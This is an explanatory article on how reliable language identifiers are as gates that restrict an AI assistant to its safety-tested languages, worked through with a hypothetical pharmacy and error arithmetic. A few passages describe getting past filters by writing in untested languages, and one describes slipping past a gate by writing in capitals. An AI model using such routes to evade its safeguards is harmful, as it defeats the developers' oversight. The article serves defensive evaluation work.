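# Reliability of automatic language identification as a safety gate for AI inputs

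## Language identification as a gate for AI inputs

Language identification is the task of automatically determining which language a text is in. A program that does this, called a language identifier, returns the text's most likely language, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) describes the basic form as supervised text classification. Developers train the program on texts whose language they already know, and it learns to predict the language code of a new one. The model that comes with fastText, an open-source library for classifying text, recognizes 176 languages, and GlotLID, which uses the same library, recognizes more than 2,000. Identifiers also run quickly. OpenLID, the 201-language identifier from *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*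 (Burchell, Birch and colleagues), processed 206,448 test sentences in 22.4 seconds.

A developer who has tested the safety of an AI system in only a handful of languages can run a language identifier on every incoming message and let the system answer only when the label is one of the tested languages. This check is a language gate. It is appealing because safety testing in every language that users might write in is expensive, while a gate costs almost nothing. Its value depends on how often the identifier mistakes an untested language for a tested one, and how often it does the reverse.

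### Safety cases and their scope

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The paper traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and divides a safety case into four components. The objectives are what the developer has to show. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, for example because it is not capable enough to do such harm even if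 it tried. The evidence is the test results, expert consultations and reports from red-teamers (people who attack a system on purpose to find its failures) that support the arguments. The scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds.

Buhl and colleagues also treat a system as unsafe by default until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A message in an untested language need not be dangerous, and the system may well handle it perfectly, but the safety argument does not cover it. Under the default rule, the developer cannot treat a lack of evidence about that language as evidence that the system is safe.

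The examples of scope in that sketch include the size of the model, its training data, who can get access and how the developer monitors use, but not language. The evidence still depends on language, because red-teamers write their attacks in particular languages. An input filter that blocks harmful requests is often a trained classifier too, and its developers measure it on example requests written in particular languages. If the filter catches 95 of 100 harmful requests in English, someone still has to measure its catch rate in Tamil or give a reason why the English figure carries over. Attackers have noticed this gap, and the documentation of Protect AI's *Language Scanner*, a ready-made gate in an open-source guardrail package, gives attacks in other languages as a reason to install one.

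The declared scope of a safety case is the set of languages for which the developer claims it holds. A developer who does not want to gather evidence in more languages can keep this scope narrow and use a gate to restrict the system to those languages.

### One message through the gate

A hypothetical pharmacy chain uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. The assistant's developer red-teamed it in English, Spanish and Hindi, evaluated its filter for harmful requests in the same languages, and declared them as the scope of its safety case. A language identification gate checks inputs before they reach the assistant.

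A customer types "¿Puedo tomar ibuprofeno con este antibiótico?", asking whether she can take ibuprofen with her antibiotic. The identifier reads the text and returns the label Spanish with a confidence of 0.97. The gate compares the label with the declared scope, finds Spanish there, and passes the message on to the assistant, which answers. Another customer asks the same thing in Portuguese: "Posso tomar ibuprofeno com este antibiótico?" This time the identifier returns Portuguese, at 0.91. Portuguese is not in the declared scope, so the assistant never receives the message, and the customer gets a notice that the service works in English, Spanish and Hindi. (The confidences are as invented as the pharmacy.)

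The gate relies entirely on the identifier's label to determine the language of a message. The two questions share most of their words, and if the identifier had labeled the Portuguese one as Spanish, every later step would have run exactly as it did for the first customer, and none would have caught the mistake. The developer also can't count on the identifier to return no label when it can't identify the language reliably. Tichý and Libovický (2026) tested four widely used identifiers in *CHALIS* and note that all four always return exactly one label. The developer can also set a minimum confidence for the gate, but this helps only to the extent that low confidence coincides with error.

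The gate also changes the safety case. The developer now argues that the assistant is safe in three languages, and separately that the messages it answers are in those languages, instead of arguing that it is safe for whatever customers type. The second claim needs its own evidence, which is the identifier's record of errors. The safety case therefore depends partly on the identifier, a tool the developer may have simply downloaded.

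### The same problem in automated driving

Regulators of automated vehicles have dealt with a similar problem for some years. A driving system that works well on a dry, marked road in daylight may not work in fog, and the manufacturer may have evidence only for the first case. Regulators describe these limits using the term "operational design domain", which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS stands for automated driving system.

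The regulation attaches duties to the definition. The manufacturer sets the boundaries. The driving system must then recognize them, determine whether the conditions for switching itself on hold, and detect and respond when one of them stops holding. It must even anticipate that it is about to leave the domain. The conditions on the regulation's list include rain and snow, time of day, fog, lane markings and the category of road. At the boundary the vehicle has to bring itself to a safe stop. (This is the wording of 2022, and the Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.)

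A language gate has the same parts: a scope declared by the developer, an identifier that has to detect when a message falls outside it, and a refusal that serves as the safe stop. The regulation applies only to vehicles, so the comparison is not a legal claim, but the regulation gives a fair picture of what taking a declared scope seriously involves. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an explainer from the German research organization, states that a planned fallback can safely handle an exit from the domain if the system reliably detects it.

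Reliable detection is harder for a language gate than for a vehicle. A vehicle can read the time of day from a clock and keep checking the weather as it drives, while the gate has to infer the language from a single text that may be only four words long. The gate's fallback is much easier to carry out, because turning away a message is simpler than stopping a car in traffic, but the person who needed an answer about her antibiotic still goes without one.

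### Measuring an identifier's errors

Researchers describe the errors of language identifiers with a few standard measures, and one hypothetical test can illustrate them all. The test contains 10,000 messages, 1,000 of them in Spanish. The identifier labels 1,200 messages as Spanish, 900 of them correctly.

- Recall is the share of a language's texts that the identifier finds: 900 of the 1,000 Spanish messages, or 90%.
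- Precision is the share of the texts with a given label that belong to it: 900 of the 1,200 messages labelled Spanish, or 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits nearer the lower one: 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75), or about 0.82.
- The false positive rate is the share of texts *not* in a language that nevertheless get its label: 300 of the 9,000 other messages, or 3.3%.

Precision depends on the mix of texts as well as on the identifier. If only 100 of the 10,000 messages are Spanish, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the identifier correctly labels 90 Spanish messages but mislabels 330 others as Spanish, so precision drops to 21%. Burchell and colleagues report false positive rates alongside F1 because the rate gives a better idea of real-world performance when some languages are far more common than others.

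A language is low-resource if there is little digital text for training or testing a system on it, and high-resource if there is a lot. In the data that Burchell and colleagues collected to train OpenLID, English has 7.5 million lines and South Azerbaijani has 532. They also sort languages by data availability on a scale from 0 to 5. Of the 188 they could place, 122 fall in the two lowest levels and 7 in the highest.

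Averaged over 201 languages, OpenLID reaches an F1 of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.033. The rate must be 0.033%, although the paper prints it without a unit and a reader could easily take it for 3.3%. Every mislabelled sentence counts as a false positive for exactly one language, so 201 rates averaging 3.3% would add up to several times more errors than there are sentences in the test. At 0.033%, they add up to about 6.6% of the sentences, which agrees well with the F1. A very low rate for each language can therefore still mean that roughly one label in fifteen is wrong. The average also doesn't give the rates for English, Spanish and Hindi, which the pharmacy's developer needs.

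### Sorting a corpus and guarding a system

Most published error rates for language identifiers come from people who had a use other than safety gating in mind. Radoła and colleagues note that developers usually run identifiers in the early stages of collecting and filtering data. They crawl the web, label the text they find, and sort it by language into corpora, large collections of text for training language models.

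Language identifiers make many mistakes when they are used to build datasets. Tichý and Libovický cite an audit of 205 languages across five datasets in which more than 8% of the samples carried the wrong language label and a further 10% were not language at all. Burchell and colleagues draw on the same audit and report that, for a significant fraction of the corpora, less than half of the sentences were in the right language. These errors are a serious problem for small languages, and they harm models trained on the data. But people who build datasets can deal with the noise by inspecting a sample by hand, as Burchell and colleagues did with their own sources, or by filtering again with a stricter setting and discarding doubtful text. Discarding a web page doesn't leave a user waiting for an answer. And a few thousand sentences of Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, make little practical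 difference to a Spanish corpus of a billion sentences.

A language identification gate labels each message, and the label decides whether the safety argument applies to it. Correct labels on other customers' messages do not make up for a wrong one. If the identifier labels a Portuguese question Spanish, the customer gets medical information from a system that nobody tested in her language, and the developer records the exchange as covered by the safety argument. If it labels a Spanish question Portuguese, the customer loses access to a service that was tested in her language.

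Different errors also matter most in the two jobs. Radoła and colleagues stress high precision for low-resource languages, because text in a dominant language easily gets mixed into a small corpus and spoils it. The pharmacy's gate is at risk from the reverse error, where the identifier labels a message in a smaller language as a dominant one. Corpus builders have much less reason to worry about that error, since a few stray texts have little effect on a large corpus. An identifier could therefore improve a good deal for corpus building without becoming a better gate for English, Spanish and Hindi.

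Measured accuracy also depends on the test text. Burchell and colleagues evaluated OpenLID on FLORES-200, a benchmark of sentences from 842 web articles on English-language Wikimedia projects, professionally translated into some 200 languages. The test has 1,012 sentences per language, which makes comparison easy and fair. But the sentences are edited prose from a single kind of source, and Burchell and colleagues warn that performance may differ on other text. Tichý and Libovický say that identifiers do well on standard benchmarks but significantly worse on text as it comes from the web.

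A question typed on a phone at a pharmacy counter probably differs more from an encyclopedia article than most web pages do. Burchell and colleagues suggest a test set that represents web data, because people often apply these classifiers to it. That would serve the corpus builders well, but the pharmacy's developer would still have to collect real customer messages, have speakers of the languages label them, and count how often the gate gets them wrong.

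## How an identifier turns text into a language label

GlotLID and OpenLID both run on fastText. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) presented fastText as a fast general-purpose classifier and tested it on product reviews and photo tags, not on identifying languages. It cuts a text into small pieces, looks up a list of numbers for each piece, and does simple arithmetic with them, without using any grammar rules.

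### From text to scores

fastText first splits the pharmacy customer's question from the previous section, "¿Puedo tomar ibuprofeno con este antibiótico?", at the spaces, which gives six words. It then cuts each word into overlapping character sequences, which are two to five characters long in GlotLID and OpenLID. A boundary mark (# here) shows where a word begins and ends, so "con" becomes "#con#" and yields ten sequences, including "#co", "con" and "on#". The Portuguese "com" also yields ten, but shares only three of them with "con". The marks distinguish a whole word from the same letters inside a longer word. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016) gives the example of the English word "her", which is treated as a different item from the "her" in "where".

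Each sequence has a vector, an ordered list of numbers (256 in both identifiers). A word that is frequent enough in the training data also has its own vector. Radoła and colleagues describe the rest of the computation. For each word, fastText adds up the vectors of its sequences, plus the word's own vector if it has one. It then averages over the words to get one vector for the whole text. Every language in the label set, the fixed list of languages that an identifier can return, has a vector of the same length. A language's score is the dot product of its vector and the text's vector, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

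These two identifiers score a text by averaging its words' scores, so word order makes no difference. If the customer typed the six words in reverse order, each language's score would stay the same. Our Spanish and Portuguese questions share "tomar", "ibuprofeno", "este" and "antibiótico", so the identifier can only tell them apart by "Puedo" against "Posso", "con" against "com", and the inverted question mark. Even that mark may be removed before identification. In *CommonLID*, a comparison of eight identifiers, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) removed punctuation and digits and lowercased the text first, because they found that this made the identifiers more robust.

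Because the arithmetic is simple, a developer can see how much each character sequence contributed to the label, as Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) point out in *GlotLID*. If the gate wrongly admits a message, the developer can trace which parts of it caused the error, although scores for single words are much less reliable than scores for sentences.

### From scores to probabilities

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

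P(l) = exp(sₗ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here l is one language in the label set and P(l) is the probability that the identifier gives it. The score sₗ is the dot product bₗ · e, where bₗ is the vector of language l and e is the averaged vector of the text. The function exp raises 2.718… to the power of the score, which makes every value positive. Σₖ is the sum over every language k in the label set, including l. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The identifier returns the language with the highest probability as the label, and that probability is the confidence.

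All the vectors come from training, which adjusts their numbers to raise the probability of the correct label. Joulin and colleagues measure the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, so the error is 0.11 when the correct label has a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 when it has a probability of 0.1. Kargaran and colleagues collected 289 million sentences in 1,832 languages and trained on most of them. Every sentence had its correct label in the list, so the training included no case where the right answer was "none of these".

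The mix of languages in training also affects the probabilities. To keep English from dominating the small languages, Burchell and colleagues sampled each language in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power 0.3. Their collection has about 14,000 times as many lines of English as of South Azerbaijani, but the training sample has only about 18 times as many. This makes sense for finding rare languages on the web, but it makes small languages far more common in the training sample than among a pharmacy's customers. A confidence of 0.9 therefore need not mean that 90% of such labels are correct at the pharmacy.

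### A forced choice

Suppose a customer writes to the pharmacy in Asturian, a language of northern Spain closely related to Spanish, and the identifier has only three labels. The scores below are invented.

| Language | Score | Probability with all three labels | Probability without Asturian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asturian | 2.0 | 0.56 | no label |
| Spanish | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| English | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

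With all three labels, the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.22. They add up to 13.09, and 7.39 divided by 13.09 is 0.56. The identifier returns Asturian, and the gate correctly refuses the message. Without Asturian, the sum shrinks to 5.70 and the probability of Spanish rises to 0.79. The message hasn't changed, and neither has the score for Spanish. The gate now admits an untested language, and it does so with more confidence than the identifier had in the correct label. (An identifier trained without Asturian would have somewhat different vectors, so the exact figures would move.)

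This is because softmax uses only the differences between scores. Scores of −8.0, −8.5 and −9.8 would also give 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09. A confidence of 0.79 therefore means that Spanish fits the text much better than the other labels do, but it may still fit poorly.

*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version of OpenLID had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic script but none for Serbian in Latin script, which is also widely used. It labelled such text as Bosnian or Croatian, and a manual inspection of one large web corpus found that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian. The third version added the missing label. By the paper's count, the three versions covered 201, 189 and 194 languages, and the Latin language was dropped in the second and restored in the third. A developer who updates the identifier can therefore change which messages the gate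 admits without changing the gate itself.

When the missing language has no close relative in the label set, the result can be less misleading. GlotLID has a label for Cherokee, but its training data didn't include the Cherokee script. Kargaran and colleagues found that GlotLID spread the probability for sentences in that script almost evenly over languages in several other scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. It still had to pick one label per sentence, and it labelled 81 of the sentences as Mandarin. But an almost even spread means low confidence, which a gate can use as a warning that it doesn't get with the Asturian message.

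The pharmacy's gate needs labels for the languages it has to keep out as well as for English, Spanish and Hindi, which it lets in. With only those three labels, every message would get one of them, and the gate would never refuse anything. Labels for close relatives of the three accepted languages matter most. For this reason, Kargaran and colleagues let their identifier choose among all 1,832 languages during classification, even when they report results for only 1,665. They also warn that a test is unrealistically easy if it leaves out languages the identifier has no label for. On one benchmark, CLD3, an older identifier from Google, had an average F1 of 0.95 in such a test and 0.75 when the other languages were included.

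Some identifiers have an extra label for text that is not language, such as program code or text with broken encoding. OpenLID-v3 has one, and *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes the making of a large multilingual web corpus, notes that GlotLID has similar labels. These labels help with such text, but a message in an unlisted language will usually resemble some listed language more than it resembles code or garbled characters. *Open-Set Language Identification* (2017) instead trained a separate model for each language, using only text in that language. Each model classifies a text as belonging to its language or not, so every model can reject the same text. This is much closer to what a gate needs, and the average F-score was 0.99. However, the experiment covered just ten languages, and the identifiers in common use still choose from a list.

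A language identifier chooses only one label from its list. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018), a survey of the field, describes the labels as mutually exclusive. Softmax builds in this exclusivity, because one language's probability can rise only if another's falls. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) note in *DIVERS-Bench* that this makes it hard to get more than one label for a message in two languages.

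Because the probabilities share a total, those of related labels can be added together. If the label set splits Arabic into several varieties, an Arabic message may get only a modest probability for each. Kargaran and colleagues add up the probabilities of the varieties to get one for the language as a whole. A developer whose safety evidence covers Arabic in general could do the same, but would first have to show that the evidence covers all those varieties.

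### Faster and slower identifiers

fastText belongs to a family of identifiers that work from short character sequences. CLD3 is in the same family, but it passes the sequences through a small neural network. *What Language is This?* (2026) describes it as a lightweight model for short texts that supports 107 languages.

A second family uses transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer represents each word according to the words around it, so word order affects the result. Developers usually take a model already trained on a lot of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples. AfroLID, a transformer identifier, covers 517 languages, and *AfroScope* (2026) fine-tunes it and two other models for African languages. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) lists insufficiently expressive models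 among the causes of error in web corpora and proposes transformers, which have more capacity, as one remedy.

The third option is to ask a large language model which language a text is in. It has no fixed label set unless the prompt supplies one, so it could in principle answer "unknown". Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5. All four scored below GlotLID while using vastly more computing power. Those models are now a generation old, so the ranking may have changed, but this approach inherently requires more computing power.

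Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also list how many languages each dedicated identifier covers and how many texts it processed per second:

| Identifier | Method | Languages | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLID-v2 | fastText | 193 | 13,123 |
| GlotLID | fastText | 1,868 | 3,127 |
| CLD3 | small neural network | 99 | 2,026 |
| AfroLID | transformer | 517 | 66 |

(They ran CLD3 on a different machine, and AfroLID would probably be much faster on a suitable graphics processor. The language counts also vary between sources, partly because versions differ and partly because some people count labels, and a language with two scripts can have two.)

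fastText is fast because it does so little. After the look-ups and the averaging, the main cost is one multiplication for each of the 256 numbers in each language's vector. That makes about 51,000 multiplications for the 201 languages of the first OpenLID and about 470,000 for GlotLID's 1,832, which helps explain why GlotLID is the slower of the two.

This speed is decisive for people who build web corpora. At the rates in the table, a million texts take GlotLID about five minutes and AfroLID more than four hours, and *FineWeb2* calls transformer identifiers too slow and expensive to run at large scale. Speed matters much less for a gate. Even AfroLID takes only about 15 milliseconds per message, which no customer would notice while waiting for an AI assistant to write an answer. Ojo and colleagues are right that transformers need more computing power and that people don't usually deploy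 them for lightweight real-time identification, but a developer guarding a medical assistant can use more computation per message than someone sorting billions of web pages. If a slower identifier made fewer wrong admissions on the pharmacy's own messages, its speed would be a poor reason to reject it.

### What the script can settle

A much simpler program can answer part of the question, which script a text uses, without any training. The Unicode standard assigns each character a number and groups characters into blocks by script. The block for Devanagari, the script of Hindi, runs from 2304 to 2431. A program can read the script directly from these numbers. *GlotScript* (2023) presents a tool that does this for 161 scripts and returns the share of each in a text. The paper also lists the scripts used to write more than 7,000 languages.

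The pharmacy's gate could use such a check to refuse any message in Greek, Thai or Georgian letters, whatever label the identifier returns. It could also safely treat a contradiction between the label and the script as a sign of an error. This would have caught the Cherokee sentences that GlotLID labelled as Mandarin, and an error that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues list, in which GlotLID labelled a Chinese reference to a report on a national park as Hebrew.

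The script alone rarely identifies the language, though. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026), a paper on speech systems that answer in the wrong language, names Armenian, Georgian and Greek as examples of the few languages with their own script, and notes that 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages use the Latin script. The check can't separate our Spanish question from the Portuguese one. It can't distinguish Hindi from Marathi, Maithili or Sanskrit either, because all four normally use Devanagari. *ILID* (2025), a benchmark for Indian languages in native scripts, includes 10,000 sentences of each. A Hindi speaker who types in Latin letters would fail a check that expects Devanagari.

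Small differences between alphabets can help an identifier distinguish languages that share a script. Ahmadi, Agarwal and Anastasopoulos (2023), in *PALI*, studied languages written in Perso-Arabic scripts, which include the Persian and Urdu alphabets. In bilingual communities, however, some people write their own language with the spelling and letters of the dominant one, so a message may lack a letter that would normally identify its language.

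Unique scripts can also make an identifier look better than it is. Sinhala, one of the main languages of Sri Lanka, has its own script, and the *Survey on Publicly Available Sinhala Natural Language Processing Tools and Research* (2019) notes that one evaluation's result reflected script identification as much as language identification. A high score on Sinhala or Greek is therefore little evidence of how well an identifier handles Spanish and Portuguese. None of the pharmacy's three languages has its own script, so its developer should leave languages with unique scripts out of any average used to judge the gate.

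*Are you speaking my languages?* suggests that checking for an unexpected script can be more practical than checking for an unexpected language, partly because readers can often make some sense of a related language in a familiar script. That is reasonable when the aim is to spare users an unreadable answer, but not for a safety gate, because a Spanish speaker may be able to follow a Portuguese message even if nobody has tested the assistant in Portuguese. Even a script check used as a simple first filter needs some tolerance. A customer may ask a question in Hindi and copy the name of the medicine from the box in Latin letters, and a gate that accepted only Devanagari would reject the question.

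## Wrong labels, wrong admissions and wrong refusals

A wrong label does not always lead to a wrong decision by the gate. If the language identifier labels a Spanish question as English, the pharmacy's gate is right to let it through, because the developer tested the assistant in both languages. If the identifier labels a question in Catalan, a language related to Spanish, as Spanish, the gate makes a wrong admission by letting through a language that nobody tested. If it labels a Spanish question as Catalan, the gate makes a wrong refusal by turning away a customer whom the safety case covers.

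The gate uses only one fact about the label, namely whether it belongs to the declared scope. The decision is right if the message's actual language falls on the same side of that line, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Label in the declared scope | Label outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Message in the declared scope | right admission | wrong refusal |
| Message outside it | wrong admission | right refusal |

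Every wrong admission or refusal involves a wrong label, but a wrong label can also lead to a right decision. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) discusses Louisiana Creole, a critically endangered language with a few thousand speakers and no label in any leading identifier. Automatic translation on social media often mistakes it for French, and Google Translate identified the paper's sample sentence as Bambara, a West African language. A gate that accepts French but not Bambara would wrongly admit the message if it were labelled French and rightly refuse it if it were labelled Bambara.

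### From label errors to gate errors

Researchers often show label errors in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true language and one column for each label. The one below uses invented figures for 1,000 messages in each of five languages.

| True language | English | Spanish | Hindi | Catalan | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 985 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Spanish | 10 | 940 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
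| Hindi | 15 | 2 | 980 | 1 | 2 |
| Catalan | 8 | 90 | 0 | 880 | 22 |
| Portuguese | 7 | 60 | 0 | 13 | 920 |

The developer works out the gate's outcomes by adding up, for each row, the columns for the languages in scope. With English, Spanish and Hindi in scope, the gate admits 992 of the English messages, 950 of the Spanish and 997 of the Hindi, along with 98 of the Catalan and 67 of the Portuguese. In total, it makes 2,939 right admissions and 61 wrong refusals among the 3,000 messages in scope, and 165 wrong admissions and 1,835 right refusals among the 2,000 outside it.

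The identifier got 295 labels wrong, and 226 of these errors led the gate to make a wrong decision. The other 69 had no effect on the gate. In 34 of them the identifier confused two tested languages, and in 35 it confused Catalan with Portuguese, both of which the gate refuses.

A different scope produces different gate errors from exactly the same labels:

| Declared scope | Wrong refusals | Wrong admissions |
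|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, Hindi | 61 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 165 of 2,000 (8.3%) |
| The same and Portuguese | 37 of 4,000 (0.9%) | 120 of 1,000 (12.0%) |
| Hindi only | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 1 of 4,000 (0.03%) |
| All five languages | 0 of 5,000 | none possible |

Suppose the developer gathers safety evidence for Portuguese and adds it to the scope. The 67 Portuguese messages that were wrong admissions are now right ones, but the gate also admits 22 Catalan messages labeled Portuguese that it used to refuse. The number of wrong admissions falls, but the *rate* of wrong admission rises because the identifier often confuses the only untested language left in the table with the tested ones. The identifier's accuracy is 94.1% in all four rows. Its publisher therefore can't state an error rate for the gate, because that rate depends on the scope a developer declares.

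Fedorova and colleagues, for example, tested OpenLID-v3 on Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian sentences from parliamentary debates. It correctly identified 79% of the Croatian sentences, 54% of the Serbian and 48% of the Bosnian. The test set labels each sentence by the speaker's country, so some sentences may be valid in more than one of the languages. Confusing these languages with one another would not matter for a gate that covers all three, but it would often cause wrong admissions or wrong refusals at a gate that covers only Croatian. OpenLID-v3 also mistook some sentences for languages outside the group. It labelled one as Slovenian because its first word, "Tome", is also a common Slovenian name, and a gate that covered only the three languages would have refused it.

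The invented figure of 9% of Catalan messages labelled as Spanish may be too high for some tools. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) tested a language-detection library on short Catalan and Spanish texts before using it on tweets, and reports high precision and recall for both languages. Galician seems to be a greater risk for the pharmacy. *FastSpell* (2024) reports that CLD2, the predecessor of CLD3, often confused Spanish and Galician on web text. CLD2 also tended to label text in capitals as the language with the most resources in that script, so it labelled many Latin-script languages as English, Spanish or French. English and Spanish are in the pharmacy's scope, so with such an identifier a customer could get past the gate in an untested language by writing in capitals.

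### When a wrong label inside the scope still matters

The 34 confusions among English, Spanish and Hindi are harmless only if nothing after the gate uses the label. Many systems use it again, for example to choose a harmful-content filter for the message.

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a content moderation system that first detects the language of a text. If it detects English, the text goes straight to a safety model, which judges whether the content is harmful. If it detects any other language, the text goes to a translator first, and the safety model judges the English translation. A Spanish message mislabeled as English would therefore skip the translator, and the safety model would have to judge the original Spanish. A gate in front of this system would still be right to admit the message, since Spanish and English are both in scope, but the message would miss a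 step that the developer relied on. An English message mislabeled as Spanish would go through the translator unnecessarily, which would add delay and could alter the wording.

The accuracy of the safety judgments also varies considerably between languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan report 97.2% in English, 70.8% in Spanish and 70.4% over 132 languages. They present the system as a proof of concept and acknowledge that its design adds a point of failure. If a developer's system accepts both English and Spanish, a message's language still affects how accurately it is judged after the gate has correctly let it in. The developer can infer little from an English result about a Spanish message that took the English route.

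The label can also matter when every language goes through the same filter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) compares several filters on implicitly hateful messages and on harmless ones that resemble them. One trained classifier typically gave harmless messages a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a single cut-off for all languages, a harmless Portuguese message is much more likely to trigger the filter than a harmless French one. A developer might therefore set a separate cut-off for each language and use the label to select it. If the cut-offs were 0.5 for French and 0.9 for Portuguese, a hateful French message with a score of 0.7 would be blocked if labelled correctly but would pass if mislabelled as Portuguese.

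Separate cut-offs would not have fixed this classifier, though, because in English it ranked a hateful message above a harmless one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The example shows how a wrong label could do damage, but not how often this happens in practice.

A developer who uses the label to choose a filter after the gate therefore needs a fifth count, of messages that were correctly admitted but sent to the wrong filter. In the invented table, this is 34 of the 2,939 correct admissions. The developer could also run the filters for all three languages on every admitted message, so that the choice of filter no longer depends on the label. But that takes more computation, and each extra filter makes it more likely that a harmless question about ibuprofen will be blocked.

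### How much admitted traffic lies outside the scope

The invented table has the same number of messages in each language, which no pharmacy ever will. To get from error rates to what the assistant actually receives, the developer needs three quantities:

- π is the share of all messages that are outside the declared scope.
- a is the rate of wrong admission, the share of those out-of-scope messages that the gate lets through.
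- r is the pass rate, the share of in-scope messages that the gate lets through.

Out of all traffic, a share πa gets in wrongly and a share (1 − π)r gets in rightly. The out-of-scope share of the admitted messages is therefore:

πa / (πa + (1 − π)r)

Suppose the pharmacy receives 1,000,000 messages, and π is 3%, a is 10% and r is 98%.

| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 950,600 | 19,400 | 970,000 |
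| Outside the scope | 3,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 953,600 | 46,400 | 1,000,000 |

The 3,000 wrong admissions are 0.31% of everything the gate admits, while the 19,400 wrong refusals are 42% of everything it refuses. In-scope messages far outnumber out-of-scope ones, so refusing only 2% of the 970,000 in-scope messages produces 19,400 wrong refusals, compared with 27,000 correct refusals from refusing 90% of the 30,000 out-of-scope messages.

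The low figure of 0.31% is only partly due to the gate. Without a gate, the figure would be 3%, the share of untested languages among the pharmacy's customers. A pharmacy where only 0.3% of messages were out of scope would get about the same result with no gate. If π were 30%, the same error rates would put 4.2% of the admitted messages outside the scope. The developer can use the share of admitted messages that are out of scope to see what the assistant is exposed to, but has to look at a and r to judge the gate itself.

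π is also harder to find out than it seems. The developer can see that the gate refused 46,400 messages, but treating them all as messages in untested languages would overstate the true number by more than half. The share of traffic that the gate refuses, which we can call R, has two parts:

R = π(1 − a) + (1 − π)(1 − r)

Solving for π gives:

π = (R − (1 − r)) / (r − a)

With R at 4.64%, this is (0.0464 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.10), or 3%, the correct value. But the correction works only if the developer has measured a and r on messages like the pharmacy's, and small errors in r have a large effect. If the developer believed that r was 97% instead of 98%, the estimate of π would fall to about 1.9%. Caswell and colleagues give a similar warning about published statistics on the languages of the web, which they suspect come from highly imperfect identifiers.

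### What the average hides

The 10% rate of wrong admission is an average over every untested language that customers use. If one of these languages accounted for 2,000 of the 30,000 out-of-scope messages, and the gate wrongly admitted 90% of them, that language alone would produce 1,800 of the 3,000 wrong admissions. The other 28,000 messages would produce 1,200, a rate of only 4.3%. The gate would then work better than the average suggests for most untested languages, but it would stop only 10% of the messages in this one.

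The overall rate can be written as a weighted average:

a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Here each aᵢ is the rate of wrong admission for one untested language, and wᵢ is that language's share of the out-of-scope messages. The average can therefore change even if the identifier does not. If the pharmacy opens a branch where many people speak the troublesome language, and messages in that language rise from 2,000 to 10,000 of the 30,000 out-of-scope messages, wrong admissions will rise from 3,000 to about 9,860. The overall rate will go from 10% to 33%, although the rate for each language will be unchanged. A safety case that gives only the 10% figure would then be out of date.

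A random sample of customers' messages is a poor way to discover such a language. In a sample of 1,000, the developer would expect about 30 messages outside the scope, with only two in this language, and could easily mistake two wrong admissions for bad luck. Collecting 200 messages in the language itself would produce about 180 wrong admissions, which would make the problem clear. The developer still has to guess which languages to collect, and close relatives of the tested languages are the obvious place to start.

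### A web crawl for a thousand languages

The importance of base rates (how common each language is in the text an identifier receives) became clear in 2020, when Caswell and colleagues at Google tried to build a text corpus in 1,000 languages. They trained identifiers similar to CLD3 on up to 1,629 languages, with the same amount of text for each. On test text kept out of training, the largest identifier had an average F1 of 90.4% and a median of 97.9%.

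They then ran a limited web crawl. The results were very noisy, so to study the problem more closely they ran a 224-language identifier, with a median F1 of 96.8% on held-out text, over about 100 billion documents. They labelled every sentence separately and kept only those whose label matched the most common label in the document. This should have removed many errors, but the corpora for most of the languages were still unusable. Fluent speakers, or speakers of a closely related language, checked samples of crawled text in 17 mostly lower-resource languages. In the median language, only 5.5% of the sentences were in the labelled language. The figure was 1% for Zhuang and 49% for Twi. Only Divehi, which has its own script, was nearly clean, at 98.8%.

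Caswell and colleagues explain a large part of this with a formula for precision:

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Here x is the share of texts in the language, r is the identifier's recall for it and f is its false positive rate. Their example has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. If 10,000 of the 100 billion pages on the web are in the language, the identifier finds 9,900 of them. But it also gives that label to 0.01% of the other pages, or about 10 million, so only about 0.1% of the resulting corpus is in the right language. If one page in a hundred were in the language, the same identifier would have a precision of 99%.

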